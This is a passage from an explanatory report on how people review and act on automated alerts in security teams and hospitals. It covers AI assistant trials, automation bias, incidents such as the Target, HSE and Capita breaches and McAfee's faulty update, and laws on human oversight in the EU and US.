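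As far as Newton and colleagues know, none of the 20 doctors used AI-based alerts. More accurate alerts might annoy doctors less, but the researchers warn that doctors might then accept them as automatically as they now dismiss them.

The interviews also suggest that the doctor who overrides an alert may not be the one who chose the drug. Junior doctors often enter prescriptions that a senior colleague has already decided on. One said of clicking through the warnings, "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". The junior doctor sees the warning but feels unable to change the decision, and the senior colleague who made it never sees the warning.

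## Measurements and interviews from security operations centres

Hospitals can count overrides because their alerts reach a doctor's screen. In security teams, many alerts never reach a person, and companies seldom publish what their analysts decided about those that do. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and short tests, and companies that sell security software ran or paid for many of them.

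### How many alerts a team can read

Prophet Security, which sells an AI system for investigating alerts, surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners in 2026. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, while the mean was close to 1,000 because the largest organisations received far more. Organisations left an average of 28% of their alerts uninvestigated. Sixty percent of respondents said an alert they had skipped later proved serious, for example because customer data was at risk.

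The 28% leaves out alerts that a team has stopped generating. Forty percent of respondents had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the resources to investigate its alerts.

SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated, based on a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training institute. TandemTrace, whose product combines AI with human analysts, sponsored the paper. The two surveys may also have counted differently, since an alert that software closes by itself could count as either handled or uninvestigated.

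The SANS paper calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to give each alert ten minutes. This is 750 hours of work a day, split into eight-hour shifts without breaks. If each analyst works five days a week, covering all seven days would take about 131 people.

Ten minutes is only enough for a quick look at an alert. Prophet's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. Handling the median organisation's 100 alerts would take about two analysts at ten minutes per alert and about 16 at 75 minutes, but 35% of the teams had fewer than ten analysts. In a team that small, people can choose the response to every alert only if they make most of the choices quickly.

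Alerts also wait an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picks them up. The wait and the investigation together take more than two hours, while criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second computer.

Some of this work comes from alerts that are correct. In interviews conducted before security teams had language models, analysts distinguished false alarms, where no security event occurred, from "benign triggers", which are technically correct but harmless. For example, a detector may find an outdated version of Java that the company knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. A more accurate detector would still raise this alert. To stop it, someone has to decide that the company accepts the risk and record that decision where the software can use it. The company may need to revisit the decision if criminals start to exploit the old version.

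### Analysts working with an AI assistant

Researchers who joined a university SOC as entry-level analysts built an AI assistant that collects logs, looks up suspicious addresses, and drafts a report with a verdict and recommended actions. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes how two researchers then handled each of eight real alert tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant.

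The paper reports an average saving of about 40%. Adding up the times for all eight tickets gives 68 minutes with the assistant and 105 without it, a saving of 36%. But people work faster on a ticket they have already solved, so the order matters:

| Average minutes per ticket | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| With the assistant | 10.0 | 6.9 |

The fairest comparison is between first attempts, where the assistant saved about six minutes, or 37%. The two sets of four tickets were different, so some of the gap may come from the tickets. The researchers were also testing their own tool, and they measured time but not accuracy.

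The researchers planted no errors, but the assistant made one. An alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a request to a website. The assistant called the request malicious and recommended isolating the web server and blocking the sender. When the analyst told it to look at the traffic itself, it found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name and changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

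The reviewer in this case prevented a needless isolation, but the correction came from checking the traffic, which the assistant could do once someone told it to. The assistant's published instructions include such a check, so a company can ask for it in advance, but would still need to make sure the software performs it.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, ran a larger test of a product from Dropzone AI. Dropzone is a corporate member of the alliance and supported the project, but the alliance says members have no influence on the content of its research. The alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying security experience to investigate two simulated alerts, either with Dropzone or by hand. One alert was about access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other about failed log-ins to a Microsoft account. People who used the AI finished 45% faster on the storage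 alert and 61% faster on the log-in alert.

The Cloud Security Alliance measured accuracy by whether people correctly decided if the case needed further action, which is closer to choosing a response than the diagnoses in most of the medical experiments. Its *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports accuracy of 97% with AI and 68% without it on the storage alert, and 85% and 63% on the log-in alert. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the accuracy without AI as 86% and 81%, which would reduce the advantage of using AI on the log-in alert from 22 percentage points to four.

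Two alerts are too few to show how people cope with a normal mix of attacks and false alarms. The alliance doesn't mention planting errors in the AI's work, so the test can't show whether people would have caught them.

Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although the people without AI made more mistakes. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to who was right, and a manager could not use it to decide which cases need a second look. Virtualization Review instead presents the ratings as a sign that the AI did not create false assurance.

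Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for analysts, tested the choice of response separately from the rest of the investigation. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 147 security professionals and 149 novices, and randomly gave half of each group Copilot. The test environment simulated two attacks, one with ransomware and one through a hijacked mailbox. Participants summarised an incident, analysed the attacker's scripts, and answered questions about the facts and the appropriate response.

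Professionals with Copilot scored 7% higher on the multiple-choice questions. After adjusting for differences in accuracy, the researchers estimate that Copilot made them 23% faster overall. On the questions about the response, however, professionals scored almost the same with Copilot (2.97 out of 5) as without it (2.95), and took 26% longer. Microsoft attributes the extra time to Copilot often needing more than 20 seconds to open, which mattered more on such a short task.

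Novices improved most on the response questions, scoring 3.87 with Copilot and 2.70 without it. An AI that recommends responses may therefore help a new Tier 1 analyst more than an experienced one. But a novice may be less able to recognise a bad recommendation, and Microsoft did not deliberately include any in its study.

Novices also overestimated how much time Copilot saved them. Their average estimate was 38 minutes, but people without it took only five minutes longer, partly because some of those people gave up. A team that asks its analysts how much time an AI saves may get a similarly inflated answer.

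Microsoft found comparable gains outside security teams. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports that Copilot made administrators about 35% more accurate and 30% faster at tasks such as solving sign-in problems.

Evidence from live operations is weaker. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not. By the third month, adopters were resolving incidents about 30% faster relative to the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Adopters may have hired more analysts at the same time. Resolution time also doesn't show whether analysts closed incidents correctly.

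### When the AI clears a malicious email

Few experiments give security analysts deliberately wrong AI advice, which is the largest gap compared with the research on doctors. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the clearest results. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent the paper tests. The agent judges whether emails reported by employees are phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money.

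In the trial, 167 security analysts each judged whether 25 reported emails were malicious. Of the analysts, 52 worked without AI and 56 saw the agent's verdict and its reasons. The other 59 received the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts, without knowing that an AI was involved.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono reversed some verdicts and attached plausible reasons to them. Every analyst's queue contained one malicious email with the verdict "not malicious" and one harmless email with the verdict "malicious". The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

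| The agent's verdict | Analysts who agreed when they saw it | Analysts who reached the same answer without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The agent misled analysts much more when it wrongly cleared a phishing email than when it raised a false alarm. When it wrongly cleared one, 46% of analysts (about 26 of 56) missed it, compared with 17% of those without AI (about 9 of 52). The small differences for "malicious" verdicts could be due to chance.

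Agreeing with the agent was still reasonable. Without AI, analysts wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared. Suppose the agent clears 20 emails, 19 of them correctly. Showing analysts its verdicts would prevent about four false flags but add about 0.3 missed phishing emails. Analysts should therefore see the verdicts unless missing a phishing email is more than about 14 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. The trial's scoring gave four times as much credit for a correct answer on a malicious email as for one on a harmless email.

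Microsoft's product goes further and closes the emails it judges harmless, so no analyst sees them. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. With the agent's real results on the 93 emails, this arrangement let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of the gain came from not reading the closed emails, and the rest from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

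The same results suggest that a company that wants a check on its AI would do better to hide the verdict from whoever reviews the cleared emails. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict caught 54% of the phishing emails, compared with 83% for those who didn't see it.

Such a check takes a lot of time. Analysts without AI spent about 2.4 minutes on each harmless email. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but the totals make sense only in minutes.) If one in 20 cleared emails is malicious, a reviewer would need nearly an hour to find each malicious email and would wrongly flag about eight harmless ones in that time. Checking a random sample would take less time and still show how often the agent makes mistakes.

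The trial also does not show that closing emails automatically is free of risk. When Bono assumed that the agent found only 80% of malicious emails, analysts found 70% with it and 79% without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss.

The analysts only had to classify emails, so the trial did not test what they would do if an AI wrongly advised them to shut down a server. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that people doing security tasks sometimes abandoned a correct answer because a language model was confidently wrong. They also ignored correct advice, often when the model sounded unsure or unclear. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes an experiment that would provide more of the missing evidence. Senior and junior analysts would handle alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while researchers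 varied the reasons, sources and confidence levels that the model displayed.

### What analysts use language models for

Banstola and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues of more than 3,000 queries that analysts submitted to a language model over ten months. The analysts, who chose how to use the model, mainly asked for explanations, scripts and summaries, and seldom used it to make decisions.

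But a log of queries can't show how the answers influenced those decisions. An analyst who asks what a command does and learns that intruders often use it may isolate the computer without further advice. Risk estimates influenced the trainee breast radiologists' decisions in the same way.

Summaries can also affect a decision by leaving out details. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes another study by Singh and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained errors, so a manager who approves a response after reading only an AI's summary may not know a fact that should have changed the decision. When analysts worked with the model, they could save effort and produce more readable and consistent summaries.

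*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Among posts describing uses of AI that people had adopted, 28% concerned scripts and search queries, 26% reports and documents, and 18% sorting alerts and responding to incidents. Analysts can test a script before relying on it but may not notice a wrong verdict on an alert.

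Some posters reported large benefits, including a senior analyst who said that the time needed to sort an alert had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two. But another poster, whose company had replaced its older automation with a language model, said that the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Of the 58 opinions about reliability, 55 were negative, as were 41 of the 47 about letting the tools work alone.

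The researchers could not verify who wrote the posts, and Reddit users may be unusually interested in new technology. The posts are better evidence of which practices exist than of how common each one is.

Security staff in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* ranked over-reliance above hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a concern. The paper suggests that their main worry has shifted from false alarms to attacks that a trusted model might dismiss. The phishing trial gives this worry some support, because analysts there were most easily misled by a wrong "not malicious" verdict. Many staff still wanted to adopt language models, partly because of competition.

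Companies may not know how much their analysts already rely on AI. In Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% used them as part of a defined workflow, while 43% used them without one. Dataminr, which sells an AI alert service, was a sponsor of the survey. Prophet found that 40% of its respondents ran AI in their SOC, which is close to the 36%, perhaps because many people don't count an analyst's private use of a chatbot.

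If analysts use AI informally, a company can require a person to approve every response without knowing that a chatbot suggested it. The company also can't measure how often the chatbot is wrong. Crowley warns that analysts may produce results they can't validate.

Reviewing AI also requires experience that junior analysts traditionally gained from routine alerts. Nath and colleagues point out that if AI takes over those alerts, companies will need another way to train the people who are supposed to check it. There is some evidence that AI can help with training. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, people who started with a language model did better on later tasks without it. The study measured short-term learning, so it doesn't show whether someone who has worked with AI for years could take over during an attack.

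### Which responses teams automate

Only about 100 of the 250 respondents to Prophet's survey used AI in their SOC, so each percentage point below represents roughly one team. In 44% of these teams, the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, and 13% also let it carry out medium-risk ones. The remaining 13% allow it only to read and sort alerts. No team gave it full autonomy.

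A separate SANS survey of 536 practitioners points to a similar level of automation. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* puts adoption of automated incident response at 39%. Swimlane sells security automation and argues that low trust is holding adoption back.

The forum posts and Microsoft's phishing agent show what these levels of autonomy can mean in practice:

| Response | Who chooses it |
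|---|---|
| Closing reported emails that look harmless | Microsoft's agent closes them automatically |
| Closing frequent alerts with little potential for harm | Some teams let a language model do this and send unusual cases to a person |
| Isolating a computer, scanning it or disabling an account | A few teams let AI act alone, but in most accounts a person approves the action |
| Changing critical systems | People, according to posters who want AI only to gather information and advise |

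Only five of the posts Nath and colleagues analysed described fully autonomous handling of routine alerts. In one, a security chief said the company's system assessed how serious an incident was and could then isolate computers or disable suspicious accounts. The earlier laptop calculation supported this kind of response.

Many teams are more cautious about closing alerts. In Prophet's survey, 57% of teams with AI require a person to review every verdict before closing the case. A person therefore checks the verdict even when the AI proposes doing nothing, but the phishing trial suggests that this review may catch fewer errors than managers expect.

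Showing analysts the AI's verdict first also makes its accuracy harder to judge. About 30% of AI users told Prophet that the AI's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's conclusion at least 90% of the time, but some of that agreement may be deference if the analyst saw the verdict first. Forty percent of teams have senior analysts check a sample of cases. These checks would measure accuracy better if the senior analysts reached their own conclusions before seeing the AI's.

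## Incidents in which alerts were ignored or automatic responses did harm

After a serious incident, investigators sometimes trace an alert from the first warning to the final damage, which surveys and short tests can't do. At Target, Ireland's health service and Capita, security software raised correct alerts and people failed to act on them in time. McAfee's antivirus and Microsoft's account protection acted automatically on false alarms. Most of these products were ordinary antivirus and malware detectors rather than AI, but their users faced the same choice of whether to let the software act.

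### Target's malware alerts in 2013

In November 2013, thieves entered the network of the American retailer Target, apparently with log-in details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Software they put on the tills copied card details as customers paid. On 30 November they installed a second program on a Target server to send the copied data out of the company.

Target's FireEye malware detector raised an urgent alert during the 2013 breach, and raised more when the thieves installed new versions of their malware around midnight on 2 December. The company's antivirus software had also flagged the same server around 28 November. Data began to leave the network on 2 December, and nobody at Target stopped it. Executives said they learned of the breach on 12 December from the Department of Justice. The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million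 customers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

FireEye's product could delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had reportedly turned that function off before the attack. Jim Finkle and Susan Heavey of Reuters, quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), attribute this to a Bloomberg article, which cited two people who had audited FireEye's role after the breach. Senate staff also wrote that Target had not allowed automatic deletion, but they relied on press reports, including Bloomberg's, so their account doesn't independently confirm it.

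Target's setting was common. Two experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers switched off automatic deletion because the product sometimes mistook harmless data for malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. A company has good reason to leave the choice to people when a false alarm can do that much harm, but it then needs people who will investigate the alerts. Target's first alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee's staff thought employees might have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised many. At Neiman Marcus, another retailer, staff reportedly dismissed almost 60,000 alarms during a breach.

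Target's analysts had about two days between FireEye's first alert and the first theft of data, so they didn't need to react within seconds. ATM Marketplace repeats the press account's claim that the software could have stopped the breach there without human intervention. That may be overstated. Automatic deletion would probably have removed the program on the server, but the thieves would still have had network access and working software on the tills. They might have found another way to get the data out unless someone used the extra time to look for them.

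### Ireland's health service in 2021

On 18 March 2021 an employee of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned, reconstructs the following eight weeks. It refers to individual hospitals by letter.

| Date | Warning | Response |
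|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware groups often use | The software was set to monitor, so it let them run, and nobody investigated properly |
| 7 May | It detected one of the tools on six HSE servers | The HSE did not notice for five days |
| 10 May | Hospital C found the same tool on two systems | Its security supplier called the risk low, believing that the antivirus software had removed the threat |
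| 12 May | The HSE's supplier raised alerts on two servers, and Hospital A reported an attack that seemed to come from the HSE | The HSE scanned the servers and wrongly concluded that the attack came from Hospital A |
| 13 May | The supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The security team asked colleagues to restart servers |

At about 01:00 on 14 May the attackers ran ransomware, which encrypts files so that the owner can't use them. To contain it, the HSE switched off all its computer systems. Doctors and nurses lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and scans. One surgeon telephoned a GP to ask where a patient was, though the patient had already had the operation. Emergency care continued, but 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning, and radiotherapy stopped at five centres.

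The attackers released a decryption key within a week, but recovery took more than four months. PwC found too little data to measure the harm to patients, partly because hospitals were also dealing with the pandemic. The case still shows that a missed security alert can disrupt care for patients whose doctors made no mistake.

The antivirus software was set to monitor, which left every response to people, but the HSE had not arranged for anyone to respond. A human was in the loop only in the sense that the software wouldn't act alone. Nobody watched the alerts around the clock. The organisation had about 15 cyber security staff for more than 70,000 devices. Two of the staff were students, and most had a background in general IT.

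Blocking the two tools on 31 March might have stopped the attack early, but it's hard to be sure. The antivirus software on the first infected computer had not updated its list of known threats for over a year, and PwC considered antivirus software alone inadequate against this kind of attacker. At Hospital C, the software detected the tool but failed to quarantine it.

Two other organisations faced the same attacker that week and largely escaped. At Hospital A, antivirus software deleted malware from several computers on 11 May. Staff then called in outside specialists, reset 4,500 passwords and changed the firewall. The Department of Health's security supplier warned it on 13 May, and the department also called in specialists, who installed stronger protection software on most of its computers. The software blocked the ransomware on nearly all of those computers.

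PwC judged that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded in the same way. The HSE's systems were larger, older and harder to defend, so the comparison isn't exact. But at both of the organisations that escaped, people made the most important decision, to treat a few alerts as signs of a wider attack, and software then did much of the blocking.

### Capita's 58-hour delay in 2023

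Capita is a British company that runs pension schemes and other services for clients. At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, a malicious file reached an employee's computer. Capita's security software raised an alert within ten minutes and gave it the second-highest priority. Capita aimed to answer 95% of such alerts within an hour, but its security operations centre took 58 hours to isolate the computer.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in its *Penalty Notice* (2025) why it fined Capita £14 million. An intruder had taken over an administrator's account by 12:21 on the first day, so isolating the compromised computer two days later did not remove them from the network. They began copying data out on 29 March and ran ransomware on 31 March. The stolen data concerned more than 6.6 million people.

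Capita told the regulator, the ICO, that its software had stopped the malicious process immediately. The ICO found that this didn't match Capita's earlier answers. In any case, the file had run long enough to download two more hacking tools. A person had to cut the computer off from the network because the SOC couldn't do it automatically.

Capita also said it had received an unusual number of alerts. High-priority alerts were at about twice their recent average, but Capita had been slow in quieter months too, answering fewer than 30% of them on time in every month since November and only 19% in January. Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO Issues a £14 Million Fine for Poor Data Security*, a law firm's summary, adds that the security operations centre often had one analyst per shift. The regulator thought that isolating the computer within four hours would probably have prevented the later damage.

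An analyst who met the one-hour target would therefore have had about three hours to spare. More analysts might have been enough, and Capita has since doubled their number. As in the earlier laptop calculation, automatic isolation would also have been sensible, because a false alarm would have interrupted one employee's work, while Capita's reviewers were missing their deadline for about three alerts in four.

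At all three organisations, there was time for a competent human review. The damage occurred because staff left alerts too long or misunderstood them. These failures support automatic containment even where attackers are slow, because a company that can't staff its reviews may do better letting software respond, even if the software is sometimes wrong.

### McAfee's faulty update in 2010

On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee sent its corporate customers a routine update to the list of viruses its antivirus software looked for. The update made the software mistake svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs in order to run, for a virus. According to an American government alert, US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), the fault affected computers with a particular version of Windows XP.

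The software responded by quarantining the file. Computers then restarted repeatedly, and many lost their network connection, according to The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010).

The McAfee update also hit hospitals. The Independent reported that it hit 2,500 of the 6,000 computers at Upstate University Hospital in Syracuse, New York, and 8,000 of 25,000 in the University of Michigan's health system and medical school. The Kentucky Kernel's *McAfee update infects hospital computers* (2010) reports that it hit about 40% of computers at the University of Kentucky's hospital, where staff followed their plan for computer failures and worked on paper.

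Two news reports agree that an antivirus program's false alarm about a file led at least one Rhode Island hospital to turn patients away, but they differ on the extent of the disruption. CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem* says that about a third of the state's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without physical trauma and postponed some planned surgery. The Portland Press Herald names only Rhode Island Hospital as sending such patients elsewhere, and quotes the hospital group's spokeswoman as saying that care continued with backup procedures.

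Quarantine is supposed to be reversible because the software moves a file instead of destroying it, but here the automatic response also disabled what people needed to reverse it. McAfee soon published a corrected update. Computers that kept restarting couldn't receive it, so technicians had to go from machine to machine. At 15 minutes each, repairing Michigan's 8,000 computers would have taken 2,000 hours. People could still limit the damage by stopping the update from spreading, and Reed reports that Michigan's staff did so remotely.

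The earlier calculation of when to act automatically treated each false alarm as a separate event, but in this case one faulty update produced the same false alarm on thousands of computers within hours. A hospital can usually work around the loss of one computer, but if it loses a third of them at once, it may have nowhere to move the work.

Asking a person to approve every quarantine would have been a clumsy remedy. An expert might have recognised the file's name, but a busy analyst could easily have approved the removal of a file labelled as a known virus. Testing the update on one computer running the affected version of Windows would have revealed the fault before any customer received it. McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing process for letting the update through. A list of essential files that the software may never remove would also have helped, and The Register says the industry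 was already using such lists more widely.

McAfee said that the only companies at risk were those that had turned on "Scan Processes on Enable", a feature that was off by default, which customers used for more thorough protection. Target's team, by contrast, had apparently switched off a protective feature to avoid disruption. Both choices were reasonable at the time, although they look like mistakes in hindsight.

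### Microsoft's account lockouts in 2025

A more recent false alarm did less damage because users could reverse the response themselves. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes how its writer found on Saturday 19 April 2025 that Microsoft had blocked their account. According to the log, someone had leaked their password. Microsoft's identity service had flagged the account as risky, much as in the case of the payroll clerk.

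In an explanation that support staff sent to some customers, Microsoft said it had discovered that it was storing some users' sign-in tokens, which keep a person logged in, when it should have kept only a record of their use. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked. On this account, the alerts did not come from a misjudgement by an AI. Microsoft dated them to 20 April, a day after the author's account was blocked.

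Administrators at several organisations reported lockouts, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Many suspected a false alarm because the affected accounts had unique passwords. Microsoft's service health dashboard, which administrators check for known faults, did not list the problem, and the person who wrote the first report learned of Microsoft's explanation from other customers.

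The author also thought the warning was false, but reset the password anyway, which unblocked the account. That was a good response whether or not the warning was true, because it took a few minutes and would have shut out a real thief. Organisations with many blocked accounts had more work to do, though the holiday weekend gave them some time. Unlike McAfee's quarantine, Microsoft's block did not disable the means of recovering from it.

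### Why incidents are a poor guide to frequency

The Capita case shows that people may not act on an alert even when the software has marked it urgent, and the McAfee case shows that quarantining a file can do harm. But these cases don't show how often either failure happens. Alerts that people handle well rarely lead to a public report. Hospital A's success is on record only because an investigator was studying the HSE's failure. Successful automatic responses are just as hard to find, since few people write about a virus that their software removed.

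Comparing the number of incidents of each type would also be misleading. A faulty automatic response can harm thousands of organisations on the same morning, and reporters hear about it within hours. An ignored alert usually harms one organisation, perhaps weeks later, and the public may never learn that there was an alert.

Cases of ignored alerts also tend to involve slow attackers, because no investigator will blame an analyst for failing to read an alert if the intruder steals the data thirty seconds later. The time that Target, the HSE and Capita had to respond therefore doesn't show how much time other organisations will have.

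Hindsight adds a further distortion, because an investigator starts from the breach and works back to the one alert that mattered, while the analyst saw that alert among many others. If one in 500 such alerts is real and each takes 75 minutes to investigate (the average in Prophet's survey), finding one real attack takes 625 hours, or nearly four months of one analyst's time. That time would be well spent if it prevented the theft of 40 million card numbers, but few of the attacks behind such alerts would grow that large. Reports on breaches seldom give these figures, which are needed to judge whether skipping the alert was reasonable.

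Even a thorough investigation may not establish what staff knew. After the infant's death at one of Penda's clinics in Kenya, nobody could tell whether the clinical officer had seen the warning. Public accounts of the Target breach also don't explain why staff failed to act.

The ICO's notice is more useful than most because it includes Capita's monthly response rates as well as an account of one alert. The rates show that the delay on 22 March was part of a pattern. Estimating how common such delays are at other companies would require the same records from companies that had no breach, which a regulator investigating a breach has no reason to collect.

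## What the law requires of the person who decides, and how jurors judge them

When someone is harmed after an alert, a regulator or a court may have to judge whether the person who chose the response did their job properly. Most of the rules about that job apply to medicine. Many of them require only that a person be able to check the AI, not that anyone does so.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

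Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. The current text (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

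Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve an AI system's actions in advance. A system that acts immediately while someone watches could comply, if that arrangement suits its risks. The rule is stricter for AI that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Lawmakers did not require the same kind of approval for medical alerts.

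The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness may not be enough, because even physicians with 20 hours of training on language models did worse when a chatbot gave them wrong advice. Article 26 also requires hospitals and other users of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

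None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. An amendment that took effect in July delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

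Even the later date is uncertain for medicine. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the deal behind the amendment kept AI medical devices in the high-risk group. But another law firm, Osborne Clarke, describes a separate Commission proposal under which the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to these devices.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.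 The conditions are stricter for health data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software proposes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and passed the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender might not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

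The ruling was about credit, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a hospital where doctors almost always follow a risk score. The court would then have to work out why they follow it, because neither a high rate of agreement nor a high override rate shows whether doctors are using their own judgement.

The EU was also still negotiating changes to the GDPR in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

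### Advice a doctor can check, and refusals a doctor must make

In the United States, software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it passes a four-part legal test. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the test. The test is already in force, but the guidance isn't binding. The software must not analyse images or signals such as ECGs. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

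To make this review possible, the FDA recommends telling doctors in plain language what data the software used, how its developers tested it, and what patient information is missing. In one of its examples, software ranks depression treatments using published studies. The FDA counts this software as a device because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient.

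The FDA thinks doctors are unlikely to have time for such a review in an emergency, when automation bias also gets worse. It therefore treats software that raises a sepsis alarm as a device. But it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that suggests a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA is more cautious about the alarm because the doctor has less time to question it. This reverses the common view that software needs more caution when it helps to choose the response, as the antibiotic software does.

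The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't made clear when a decision counts as time-critical. The agency's guidance also doesn't require doctors to do the review that the software makes possible.

Some states require a human decision when a health insurer refuses to pay for care. A California law that took effect in January 2025 allows only a physician or another qualified professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

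These laws restrict refusals but leave insurers free to approve care automatically. This is sensible if a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong approval, especially since insurers save money by refusing. But a director who has hundreds of refusals to sign in a day may review them no more carefully than an overloaded analyst reviews alerts.

### Medical AI that acts without a clinician

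Regulators have also let AI make some medical decisions by itself. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Staff in an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist or repeat the test in a year. No doctor has to interpret the images. In the trial behind the authorisation, it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 91% of the others.

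The FDA limited the software's use to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and excluded some groups, such as pregnant patients. The software also can't start treatment. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist, so the action threshold for a referral is low. A missed case is more serious, because the patient may wait a year for another test.

A pilot in Utah allows the health company Doctronic to use AI to renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, and includes a procedure for escalating cases automatically.

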